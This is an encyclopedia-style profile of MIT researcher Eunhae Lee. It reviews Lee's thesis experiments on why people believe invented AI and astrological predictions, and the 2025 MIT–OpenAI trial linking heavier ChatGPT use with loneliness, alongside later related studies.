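# Eunhae Lee, MIT researcher on human–AI interaction

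## Education, MIT affiliations and current role

Eunhae Lee is a researcher in human–AI interaction, the study of how people perceive and use AI systems and how those systems affect them. Lee earned two master's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024 and worked with the MIT Media Lab, where engineers, designers and social scientists study new technology.

Lee's public work consists mainly of two projects. The first is the research for Lee's master's thesis, published as *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), on why people believe an AI system's predictions about them. Its best-known result is that people who found invented astrological predictions about themselves convincing tended to find invented AI predictions convincing too. The second is a four-week trial of ChatGPT by the Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot. In *How AI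 and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. Lee is the fourth of the paper's eleven authors.

### From Bryn Mawr to two MIT degrees

Lee received a Bachelor of Arts in 2015 from Bryn Mawr College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. The thesis's title page lists the degree and year but not the subject. The professional acknowledgments begin with MIT, so Lee's work between Bryn Mawr and graduate school is undocumented.

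At MIT, Lee wrote a single thesis for both a Master of Science in Engineering and Management, through the Integrated Design and Management program (IDM), and a Master of Science in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, through the department of the same name (EECS). Lee submitted the thesis on 16 August 2024, and it is dated September 2024.

IDM combines training in design, engineering and business. One graduate, for example, concentrated on design research and human-centered design, which starts from the needs and habits of a product's users, according to a biography published by the Industrial Designers Society of America. The graduate also took a medical technology startup through an MIT accelerator, a program that helps students found companies. IDM is part of a larger MIT program called System Design and Management, so MIT Libraries catalogues Lee's thesis under that program and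 EECS. Joan Rubin, executive director of System Design and Management, and Leslie Kolodziejski, who chaired the EECS committee on graduate students, accepted the thesis.

Sheng-Hung Lee, an industrial designer, also combined IDM with a second department, mechanical engineering, according to a Design4Drupal profile. Sheng-Hung Lee and Eunhae Lee are different people, but their shared surname and program make them easy to confuse.

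Lee's thesis had to satisfy the requirements of both a design and management program and an engineering department, and it combines elements of both. It includes a simulated investment game with a dashboard, which gave participants a reason to think that an AI system had analysed their behaviour. It also includes the survey questions and, in an appendix, the code for the statistical models. In the acknowledgments, Lee calls the dual degree a "winding path" and thanks the advisors and administrators of both programs for their guidance.

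### Supervisors and the Fluid Interfaces group

Manish Raghavan of EECS and Pattie Maes of the Media Lab supervised the thesis. Raghavan's role follows from the computer science degree. The Media Lab is separate from both IDM and EECS, so Maes's role most likely came from the thesis's subject, as her group already studied how people respond to AI.

Raghavan studies the social consequences of algorithms. According to a 2024 profile from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS), he wrote his doctoral thesis at Cornell University on the societal impacts of algorithmic decision-making and joined the MIT faculty in 2022. Lee studies a related topic, how people respond to an algorithm's statements about them.

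Maes founded and directs Fluid Interfaces, an MIT Media Lab research group that designs computer interfaces to work as natural extensions of the mind and body. The lab's *Theme* page on human–AI interaction lists it as one of the group's lines of research, and a similar page covers the group's work on attention, memory and learning.

Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies. In one from 2023, Maes, the Media Lab researcher Pat Pataranutaporn and two colleagues found that shaping people's beliefs about an AI system beforehand could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. In a 2024 project, researchers reported that talking with an AI-generated version of their future self reduced people's anxiety and strengthened their sense of connection to that self. In another 2024 study, Auren Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes examined how users of companion chatbots, which simulate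 a friend or partner, differ in their habits and loneliness. Lee's thesis, like the 2023 study, concerns belief that does not depend on how well a system performs. The trial with OpenAI examined chatbots and loneliness on a much larger scale.

Lee's acknowledgments state that Fluid Interfaces provided resources for the thesis research and gave feedback as it progressed. Lee calls Pataranutaporn, who later became an assistant professor at MIT, a collaborator. Judith Amores of Microsoft Research also gave feedback, and Jinjie Liu of Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science advised on the analysis. The acknowledgments don't establish whether Lee held a formal position in Fluid Interfaces.

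Lee also thanks advisors and colleagues at the MIT AgeLab for early guidance. The lab, founded in 1999, works with companies, governments and non-governmental organizations to improve the lives of older people and their caregivers. The thesis is not about aging, and Lee does not say in the acknowledgments whether the connection was a job, a research placement or informal advice.

### Media Lab affiliation and current post

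Lee's research papers list a Media Lab affiliation, although Lee's degrees came through other parts of MIT. The first experiment in the thesis also appeared as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before journal review. *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) lists Lee as first author and corresponding author, the contact for questions about the work. Lee's co-authors are Amores, Pataranutaporn and Maes. The preprint is the clearest evidence that Lee has led a research project.

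The trial was a larger collaboration between seven authors who list the Media Lab as their affiliation, including Lee, and four who list OpenAI. Two of Lee's co-authors, Maes and Pataranutaporn, were also involved in the thesis project. The two institutions announced the research on 21 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, where "affective use" means use with an emotional side. The text of the trial that lists Lee's affiliation is dated 25 March 2025.

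That is Lee's latest dated affiliation. It comes about six months after the master's degrees, but it does not prove that Lee was employed at the Media Lab in March 2025, because the paper gives no job titles and researchers commonly list the institution where they did the work, even if they have since left. The Media Lab's publication page for the trial uses a slightly different title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Lee is again the fourth author, but the page gives only a year and no individual affiliations. Lee's position in 2026 is undocumented. "MIT researcher" is accurate for the work of 2024 and 2025 but may be out of date for Lee's present job.

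### Public appearances

The trial drew wide press attention, and Cathy Mengying Fang, its first author, spoke for it. The MIT Media Lab maintains a list of the coverage, which includes an interview with Fang by Meghan McCarty Carino of the radio program *Marketplace*. Fang is also the researcher who comments in the Media Lab's news article *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, cautioning readers against drawing too strong a conclusion from the link between heavier use and worse outcomes. The Media Lab's summary of the coverage does not mention Lee. It is common for one person to speak for a paper with eleven authors, and this indicates little about how much each of them contributed. Fang's remarks to the press are therefore not evidence of Lee's opinions.

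Lee has a small public profile outside the research. No interview, recorded talk, personal website or Media Lab profile was found. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies and supplied those for the thesis research, has an author page titled *Eunhae Lee*. The page has no biography and lists one paper, the 2024 preprint. Prolific labels the paper peer-reviewed but lists its place of publication as a preprint server, where posting does not require peer review.

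The best source for Lee's views is the thesis, which is free to read and reuse. It still needs some care, because the chapter on AI and astrology adapts the preprint with three co-authors, and Lee writes "we" through much of the thesis. Lee switches to "I" to introduce a proposed experiment on self-fulfilling prophecies, which would test whether an AI system's prediction about a person can lead that person to act in ways that make it come true. As a practical lesson, Lee argues that designers of AI systems should manage users' expectations and encourage a balanced trust, with room for skepticism.

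### Random assignment and regression coefficients

In both projects, researchers assigned participants to conditions at random. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups, so researchers can read a later difference between them as an effect of the condition. In the trial, the form of chatbot and the kind of conversation were randomly assigned, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a five-minute daily minimum. A link between long chats and loneliness is therefore only an association, since the chats may make people lonelier or lonelier people may chat for longer. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI paired the trial with an observational study of ordinary ChatGPT use, which has the same limitation throughout. Researchers often express such links as a regression coefficient (β), the estimated change in an outcome for a one-unit change in a predictor, with the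 other predictors held fixed. Lee and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.27 for interest in the topic of a prediction, which means that participants who were one point more interested, on a five-point scale, rated the prediction's validity 0.27 points higher on a seven-point scale. Fang and colleagues used one standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants differed from the average, as the unit for daily time with the chatbot, so their coefficients for time do not give the change per minute.

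## Experiments on why people believe AI predictions

Lee, Pataranutaporn, Amores and Maes analyzed data from 238 participants twice. The first analysis appeared in a 2024 preprint. Lee added the second in the thesis, along with a plan for another experiment.

The first analysis concerns rational superstition, a term Lee takes from earlier scholarship. It means trust in AI based on its scientific image and on intuition rather than on evidence that it works. Astrology is a useful comparison because it also predicts an uncertain future, but without scientific support. If people judged AI by evidence, their belief in its predictions should be only weakly related to their belief in horoscopes.

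The second analysis concerns prediction valence, meaning whether a prediction about a person is favourable or unfavourable. It draws on the personal validation effect, also called the Barnum effect, which is the tendency to judge a statement about oneself accurate because it is agreeable or seems personal. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave participants generic personality statements and told them the statements were specific to them, and they rated the statements as highly accurate.

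### The investment game and the invented predictions

The researchers recruited 300 adults and excluded 62 who gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks. They told participants that astrology, personality psychology and an AI model would each produce a personal prediction about their investing. In fact, the researchers had written the predictions in advance and used ChatGPT-4 to vary the wording. They randomly assigned participants to receive favourable or unfavourable predictions, and the final sample had 119 people in each group.

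A participant in the favourable group first enters a birth date, answers twelve short personality questions and completes a questionnaire about financial risk. The participant then sees a "customized" portfolio recommendation, which is the same for everyone, and plays a game that involves dividing $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds, each representing a year. Every round begins with market news, and a fixed sequence of good and bad markets changes the odds of a gain. The researchers promise extra pay for good results.

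The three predictions then appear in random order. The AI version begins "Within the digital echo of your actions" and describes a model that predicts future choices from clicks and likes. According to this model, the participant is "more likely to make rational investment decisions" and will earn above-average returns. The astrology version opens with the Moon and Saturn, and the personality version with the profile from Myers-Briggs, a popular personality test. After those openings, all three make the same claims in nearly the same words. In the unfavourable group, the predictions describe an impulsive investor with below-average returns.

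The participant rates how much they agree with eight statements about each prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements cover four measures, with two statements for each. Validity is how convincing and accurate the prediction seems. Personalization is how well it describes the participant and how much the participant identifies with it. Reliability is how much the participant trusts the source, and usefulness is how helpful the prediction seems, especially for future decisions. After the ratings, the participant answers questions about thinking style, paranormal beliefs, attitude to AI, gullibility and personality. The researchers then reveal the deception and let the participant withdraw.

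### Three hypotheses

The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance. The data supported their first hypothesis, that people who believed the astrology and personality predictions more would also believe the AI predictions more. Lee averaged the four ratings into one score for each source and held participants' other characteristics fixed. A one-point higher astrology score was associated with a 0.31-point higher AI score, and a one-point higher personality score with a 0.46-point higher AI score. All the predictors together accounted for 76% of the variation in AI scores.

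The second hypothesis was that analytic thinkers would find AI predictions more credible than the other two kinds of prediction. To measure cognitive style, the researchers combined a four-question test, in which the obvious answer is usually wrong, with a questionnaire about enjoyment of difficult thinking. The results did not support the hypothesis. Analytic thinkers rated the validity of AI predictions slightly higher, but neither this difference nor the differences between sources were statistically significant.

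Results were mixed for the third hypothesis, that personal characteristics would affect how people rated predictions from different sources. The table gives the main coefficients for the rated validity of AI predictions. Because the questionnaires use different scales, the last column converts each coefficient into the approximate change in rating for one standard deviation, a typical difference between participants.

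| Characteristic | Observed range | Change in validity per point (95% confidence interval) | Change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief | 15 to 95 | +0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) | +0.4 |
| Favourable attitude to AI | 4 to 40 | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.06) | +0.3 |
| Interest in one's future investing | 1 to 5 | +0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | +0.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 1 to 7 | −0.15 (−0.30 to −0.01) | −0.2 |
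| Age in years | 19 to 75 | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.00) | −0.2 |
| Analytic cognitive style | −4.29 to 2.61 | +0.13 (−0.01 to 0.26) | +0.2 |

All of these associations are modest. The one for cognitive style is not statistically significant, but it is about as large as the significant one for conscientiousness, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect of analytic thinking. Gullibility, familiarity with the source and level of education had no significant overall association with validity.

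Only two characteristics clearly differed by source in how strongly they were associated with belief. Paranormal belief was more strongly associated with belief in astrology than with belief in AI, while a favourable attitude to AI was much less strongly associated with belief in astrology. For the second difference, Lee gives a coefficient of −0.24 in the text but −0.03 in the full results table. The smaller figure fits Lee's description of an effect that "mostly" disappears for astrology.

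### How much favourable predictions gained

Participants rated favourable predictions higher on all four measures. The averages below cover all three sources.

| Rating | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference in points | Increase in Lee's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 | 42% |
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 | 36% |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 | 27% |
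| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 22% |

The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages Lee highlights. The percentages come from model estimates for a reference case, a woman with a bachelor's degree rating an AI prediction, so they do not exactly match the averages. They also depend on where the scale starts. The average validity ratings differ by 32% on a scale from 1 to 7, but would differ by 44% if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6.

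The unfavourable group's average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, on every measure. Lee's finding that people generally found the invented predictions convincing therefore applies only to the favourable ones. Even participants who received favourable predictions accepted the prediction more readily than they trusted its source. For favourable AI predictions, Lee estimated that reliability ratings were about 0.9 points lower than validity ratings.

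Participants found favourable predictions more believable than unfavourable ones, by about the same margin whether the source was AI, astrology or personality psychology. The experiment therefore does not show that AI makes people especially open to flattery.

Lee also looked for characteristics that widened or narrowed the gap. Only gullibility had a significant effect on validity. Each additional point on the gullibility scale, which ran from 6 to 39, narrowed the gap by 0.06 points. One might expect gullibility to widen the gap instead, but Lee suggests that participants who had just endorsed a flattering prediction were reluctant to describe themselves as easily fooled.

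Lee also reports smaller, less secure effects of cognitive style, paranormal belief, attitude to AI and age on some of the other ratings. Each coefficient shows how an effect on one rating differs from the effect on validity, so the validity coefficient has to be added to get the full effect. For example, Lee concludes that a favourable attitude to AI widened the gap in reliability, because the coefficient for that rating was −0.02. Adding the validity coefficient of +0.04 gives +0.02, which would mean a slightly narrower gap. This can't be checked in the appendix, because its table for this analysis repeats the coefficients from the first analysis. Lee had not preregistered these comparisons and presents them as exploratory.

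### Flattery, self-knowledge and rating habits

Because participants were randomly assigned, the predictions must have caused the gap between the two groups, but why they did so is less certain. The experiment included no neutral prediction, so it cannot show how much the favourable wording raised ratings and how much the unfavourable wording lowered them. Participants may also have judged the predictions by what they knew about themselves. They had just played ten rounds of the game, and someone who had invested cautiously could reasonably reject a description of an impulsive investor. Lee also notes that favourable predictions probably matched people's views of themselves.

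This also limits the comparison with Forer's experiment, which used statements vague enough to fit almost anyone. Lee's participants read fairly specific claims about their investing, so the results are stronger evidence that people accept good news about themselves than that they mistake vague statements for personal ones.

The comparison between sources is also experimental, because every participant rated all three in random order. Participants rated astrology 0.66 points lower than AI on validity, and their ratings of AI and personality psychology did not differ significantly. Because the opening sentences differed along with the labels, the mention of the Moon and Saturn may explain part of astrology's lower rating.

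The link between belief in AI and belief in astrology is a correlation, and people's rating habits could explain much of it. Each participant rated three very similar predictions in a row using the same eight statements, and agreement always counted as belief. A person who tends to agree with survey statements would give all three high scores even without being superstitious, and so would a person who thought the shared description was true.

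The paranormal belief scale provides partly independent evidence because its questions are not about investing. They cover psychics, horoscopes, unlucky numbers, life after death, and conventional religious beliefs such as the existence of God. Agreement always raised the score on this scale too, but that was also true of the gullibility questions, and people who called themselves gullible did not rate AI predictions higher. A general habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

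When Lee controlled for the astrology and personality scores in the thesis's regression, paranormal belief, conscientiousness and age no longer predicted belief in the AI predictions, but a favourable attitude to AI still did. People with strong paranormal beliefs seem to have been more willing to accept all three predictions, without any special faith in AI. This supports a modest version of rational superstition, in which some people believe AI predictions for the same reasons they believe other predictions about themselves. A stronger test would measure belief in astrology on a different day and show each participant a prediction from only one source.

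Lee acknowledges several limits. The predictions covered a single topic, and participants saw them once, as plain text, without a conversation. The questionnaires relied on self-reports, so people may have given answers that made them look good, and asking similar questions throughout may have inflated the correlations. The statistical model also did not remove all the dependence between successive ratings, which Lee says may limit the validity of the results. Neither analysis appears to have been published in a journal.

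### Fortune-telling with real chatbots

Lee's participants read prepared texts and never used a working AI system. Two later studies looked at people who ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. In one, *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 posts on the Chinese platforms RedNote and Weibo and interviewed 20 users. About 61% of the posts were positive about the practice and 6% were negative. Some users praised the chatbots' accuracy, and others joked about them. Lin and colleagues suggest that users read vague or personalized answers in ways that confirm their existing beliefs, which is consistent with the Barnum effect. Some users worried that AI simply tells people what they want to hear.

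*Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, offers a similar explanation for users' reports of "scarily" accurate readings. It also notes that people are more likely to post on social media about a striking success than about a dull or mistaken prediction, and that skeptics rarely join the discussion. The high share of positive posts is therefore weak evidence of how most people would react. Both studies show that Lee's question is relevant to real chatbot use, but neither replicates the valence result, because neither randomly assigned people to favourable or unfavourable readings.

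In the interviews, Lin and colleagues also found that the readings rarely changed users' initial beliefs or decisions, although some reported small changes in behaviour. Many users wanted emotional support more than an accurate forecast.

### Can a prediction make itself come true?

Lee proposed an experiment in which participants would play ten rounds of the investment game and then receive an invented AI prediction about how well they control their emotions when investing. The prediction would be favourable or unfavourable at random. Participants would then play more rounds, and the researchers would record changes in their investments, emotions and decision times. Lee was also considering a version with two or three predictions spread over the second half of the game.

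Lee expected people who received favourable predictions to invest with more emotional discipline, and the others to invest with less. A difference between the two groups would be good evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A change from the first half to the second would be weaker evidence, because practice alone could produce it and the plan does not describe a group that receives no prediction. There is no public report that Lee has run the experiment.

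Other researchers have since tested a related idea. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four experiments with 1,305 people using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. One box always held $1. A second box held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The contents were already fixed when the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. A participant who thought that the AI could foresee the choice might still take only the second box.

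In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only the second box when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had set the contents. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with AI and 15% with a random process. The AI predictor was fictitious, as in Lee's research. Some participants first exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but this made no significant difference. In a third experiment, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions from a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than those from AI. This fits Lee's finding that belief in AI predictions resembles belief in predictions from other sources.

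The last experiment came closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Over five rounds, the supposed AI never changed its prediction for a given participant, yet its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% as participants changed their behaviour. Naito and Shirado attribute the rise to the predictions' influence on behaviour, but there is a simpler explanation in the payoffs. The increase came from the group that the AI always predicted would take both boxes. In that group the second box was always empty, so anyone who chose it alone earned nothing and had good reason to switch. The experiments show that belief in an AI's foresight can affect a choice, but they do not test Lee's more specific idea that people come to behave like the favourable or unfavourable description they have read.

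### Lee's advice on trust

Lee recommends that AI systems deliver predictions in a neutral tone, offer balanced perspectives and warn users that they may be biased toward agreeable answers. Explanations should prompt people to think, for instance by including questions, because an explanation that matches a user's existing beliefs can increase misplaced trust. Lee also wants mental health chatbots to keep users' expectations realistic and calls for better public education about what AI can and cannot do.

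The experiment did not test any of these measures. A neutral tone has the strongest support, because valence had a clear effect under random assignment. But the unfavourable predictions were unwelcome in content as well as tone, and people might reject an accurate warning even if a system words it neutrally.

The evidence that education helps is weaker. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology made no significant difference to how much participants believed the predictions, and Lee concludes that knowing more about a source does not by itself help people judge how much to trust it. Naito and Shirado found that participants with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar. Lee suggests testing whether education programs reduce the bias toward favourable predictions.

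## The 2025 trial of chatbot use, loneliness and dependence

In the 2025 trial, participants talked with a working chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers measured how lonely they felt and how dependent on it they had become. Participants in Lee's thesis research had only read a few invented paragraphs about themselves.

Fang, Lee, Maes and Pataranutaporn wrote the paper with Auren Liu, Valdemar Danry and Samantha Chan of the Media Lab, and Jason Phang, Michael Lampe, Lama Ahmad and Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI. Lee's place as fourth author suggests a contributing rather than a leading role. The paper does not list each author's contributions, so it is unclear whether Lee helped to design the trial, run it or analyse the data.

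Lee also co-authored the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which draws on an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, according to Fortune (2025). Very high use was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

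The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining one of three modes with one of three types of conversation.

Participants typed in the text mode. The other two modes used speech, with different instructions to the model. The engaging voice was expressive and emotionally responsive, while the neutral voice was more formal and restrained.

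Participants in the open-ended conditions could talk about anything. Those in the personal conditions received a daily prompt about their own lives, such as what they were grateful for, so their use resembled that of a companion chatbot. The non-personal prompts covered subjects such as how historical events influenced technology, which is closer to how people use a general assistant.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished, or about 109 in each of the nine conditions. Losing 61% of participants is a weakness even in a randomized trial. If people left for reasons connected with their condition, such as a dislike of talking aloud to a machine, the remaining groups may have differed from the start. The finishers were also willing to do a daily chatbot task for a month, so they may not represent chatbot users in general.

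### How the researchers measured the outcomes

The trial had four main outcomes, all from questionnaires:

- **Loneliness** is the average of eight answers about how often a person feels, for example, isolated or without companionship. It runs from 1 to 4.
- **Socializing** with real people is the average of six answers about how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, feels close to and could ask for help. It runs from 0, for nobody, to 5, for nine or more people.
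- **Emotional dependence** is distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it, scored from 1 to 5.
- **Problematic use** is excessive or compulsive chatbot use with harmful consequences, also scored from 1 to 5.

A higher score is worse on every scale except socializing. That scale counts people rather than hours, so it could miss a drop in the time someone spends with the same friends.

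### What ten more minutes a day would imply

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum the researchers had asked for. Individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, so some people fell short of that minimum. Over four weeks, the average participant spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT and the heaviest user about 13 hours.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, participants who chatted for longer each day had worse final scores on all four outcomes. The regression coefficients in the table control for each participant's starting score. The last two columns use these coefficients to compare a participant with another who chats for ten minutes longer each day.

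| Outcome | Scale | β for daily duration | Implied difference for ten extra minutes | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | +0.11 | 4% |
| Socializing | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | 4% |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | +0.37 | 9% |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.15 | 4% |

The coefficients are per standard deviation of daily use, so converting them to minutes requires knowing how many minutes one standard deviation is. Fang and colleagues do not state this, but the confidence intervals in an appendix imply about 2.7 minutes. A ten-minute difference in daily use is then about 3.7 standard deviations, which at 0.03 points each gives a difference in loneliness of 0.11 points. Reading the coefficient as a change per minute would give 0.3 points, nearly three times too much.

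A difference of 0.11 is roughly equivalent to one person moving one of the eight loneliness answers up by one step, say from "rarely" to "sometimes". The difference in socializing is also about one step on one question. The difference in emotional dependence is larger, at more than a third of a point.

Most participants chatted for close to five minutes a day. Fifteen minutes is far above the average, and the heaviest user was about eight standard deviations above it, so a few heavy users may have strongly influenced the estimates. If the relationship is not a straight line, even these modest figures for ten extra minutes could be well off.

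The coefficients also compare participants with one another, so they do not mean that heavy users became lonelier over the month. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end, so a heavy user could have improved and still finished lonelier than a light user with the same starting score.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial (β = 0.13). This is the result closest to Lee's earlier research on belief in AI. Because the researchers did not assign trust at random, trust may make people more dependent, or people who rely on a chatbot may come to trust it.

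### What changed in the October 2025 revision

The authors revised the paper in October 2025, under the slightly different title used on the Media Lab's page. The subtitle no longer includes the word "randomized", although the abstract still describes a randomized controlled experiment. The conclusions about the nine conditions changed more than the title did.

| Subject | March 2025 | October 2025 |
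|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice | No significant effect |
| Type of conversation | Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness and less dependence, and non-personal topics with more dependence among heavy users | No significant effect |
| Daily duration | Longer use went with worse scores on all four outcomes | The same pattern, in every condition |
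| Trust in the chatbot | More trust went with more dependence | More trust and social attraction went with more dependence and problematic use |

The revision supersedes the March version and withdraws its claims about voice and topic, including that an engaging voice protects people from loneliness and that personal conversations make them lonelier. It keeps the link between frequent use and loneliness, which Fortune emphasized in March 2025.

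The March paper already contained evidence for the newer conclusion. In one model, which used scores from across the weeks of the trial, neither mode nor conversation type had a significant effect. The claims about voice and topic came from separate regressions on the final scores, some of which adjusted for how long participants chatted and allowed the effect of a condition to vary with that duration.

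A drawback of that approach is that participants decided how long to chat after the researchers had assigned their condition, which may have influenced their choice. Suppose an engaging voice leads some people who are not lonely to chat for ten minutes, while only lonely people type for that long. Comparing voice and text users at ten minutes would then make the voice seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. The regressions also covered many combinations of conditions and outcomes, so some would probably look significant by chance.

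In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions, but loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use did not differ measurably. It is therefore also unlikely that the conditions had no measurable effect on these outcomes simply because they were too similar.

The trial could have missed a small effect. Each mode had about 327 participants, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Controlling for starting scores raises that chance. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect of voice or topic within four weeks, but weaker evidence against a small effect or one that takes months to appear.

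### Why longer use may not be the cause

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no group without a chatbot and write that "we cannot establish causation". They were less careful in the March discussion, where they wrote that extended daily interactions "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". The revised abstract is closer to the evidence, describing worse outcomes among people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" without stating that the chatbot caused them.

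The regression compares people who had the same loneliness score at the start, which addresses much of the concern that heavy users were lonelier to begin with. Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness far better than duration did, with a coefficient of 0.88. Analysing the change in loneliness instead of the final score would give exactly the same coefficient for duration, as long as the model still controlled for the starting score.

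But a starting score cannot account for what happened during the month. A participant who broke up with a partner in the second week might feel lonelier and spend the evenings talking to ChatGPT. That person would finish with a high loneliness score and a high daily chat time, even if the conversations helped. Illness or losing a job could have the same effect. A short questionnaire also measures loneliness imperfectly, so one of two people with the same starting score may have been lonelier and chatted more.

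Time spent with the chatbot is linked to emotional dependence and problematic use partly by definition. People who feel they need a chatbot will tend to use it more, and the problematic-use scale partly measures excessive use. The link is useful as a warning sign because companies can easily track minutes of use, but it is weaker evidence that extra minutes create dependence.

Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but it might have fallen without ChatGPT, and there was no comparison group to test this. People who join a study when they feel unusually lonely often feel better a month later, and some may enjoy taking part. The non-personal conditions offer a partial comparison, because those participants used the same chatbot without being asked to discuss their lives. They did not differ significantly from the personal groups, which suggests that intimate conversation had no large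 effect of its own but does not show what effect chatbot use as a whole had.

A more direct test of heavy use would assign some participants to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for thirty. It would also cover a level of use that Fang and colleagues could not study, because the heaviest user in their trial averaged less than thirty minutes a day.

### A French trial with a control group

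In 2026, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran a much larger trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They assigned half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half continued as usual, which provided a comparison the MIT and OpenAI study lacked. The sample included 12,365 French adults, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

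Compared with the control group, the group assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call someone.

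This result is better evidence of harm than the association in the 2025 trial, because the researchers randomly chose who was told to talk to AI. They had also set out their methods in a pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), so they had less freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The result makes it more plausible that some of the link between chatbot use and loneliness in the 2025 trial was causal.

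Fréget and colleagues, however, tested the effect of asking people to have daily personal conversations, while the duration result in the 2025 trial concerns people who chose to chat for longer. The French result therefore does not show that fifteen minutes is worse than five. It also does not contradict the 2025 trial, which did not find a difference between personal and non-personal conversations, because everyone in that trial used a chatbot and the groups were far smaller. With about 6,000 people in each group, the French trial could detect differences of around 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect can be statistically clear but small for the average person.

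The control group also had no daily task in place of the conversations. Thinking about personal problems every day might lower some people's mood, whether they discuss them with AI or write about them in a diary. Participants kept their own record of whether they had followed the instructions. They also knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

In a smaller trial, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly paired fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. The trial does not support the idea that a chatbot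 can replace human contact, but it also does not show that the chatbot made students lonelier. With around 100 students in each group, it could easily have missed an effect as small as those the French trial could detect.

### Does loneliness come first?

A year-long survey addresses more directly whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbot use makes people lonely. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times. Each time, 26% to 30% of participants reported using chatbots for social purposes, according to PsyPost.

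People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to report more isolation later. The researchers accounted for major events, such as a breakup or a move, that could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The results suggest a loop in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots and chatbot use then makes them lonelier.

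The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots deepen their loneliness. Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation when they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The study was exploratory, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* notes, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. These findings are a good reason to read the duration results in the 2025 trial as at least partly reflecting who chose to keep talking.
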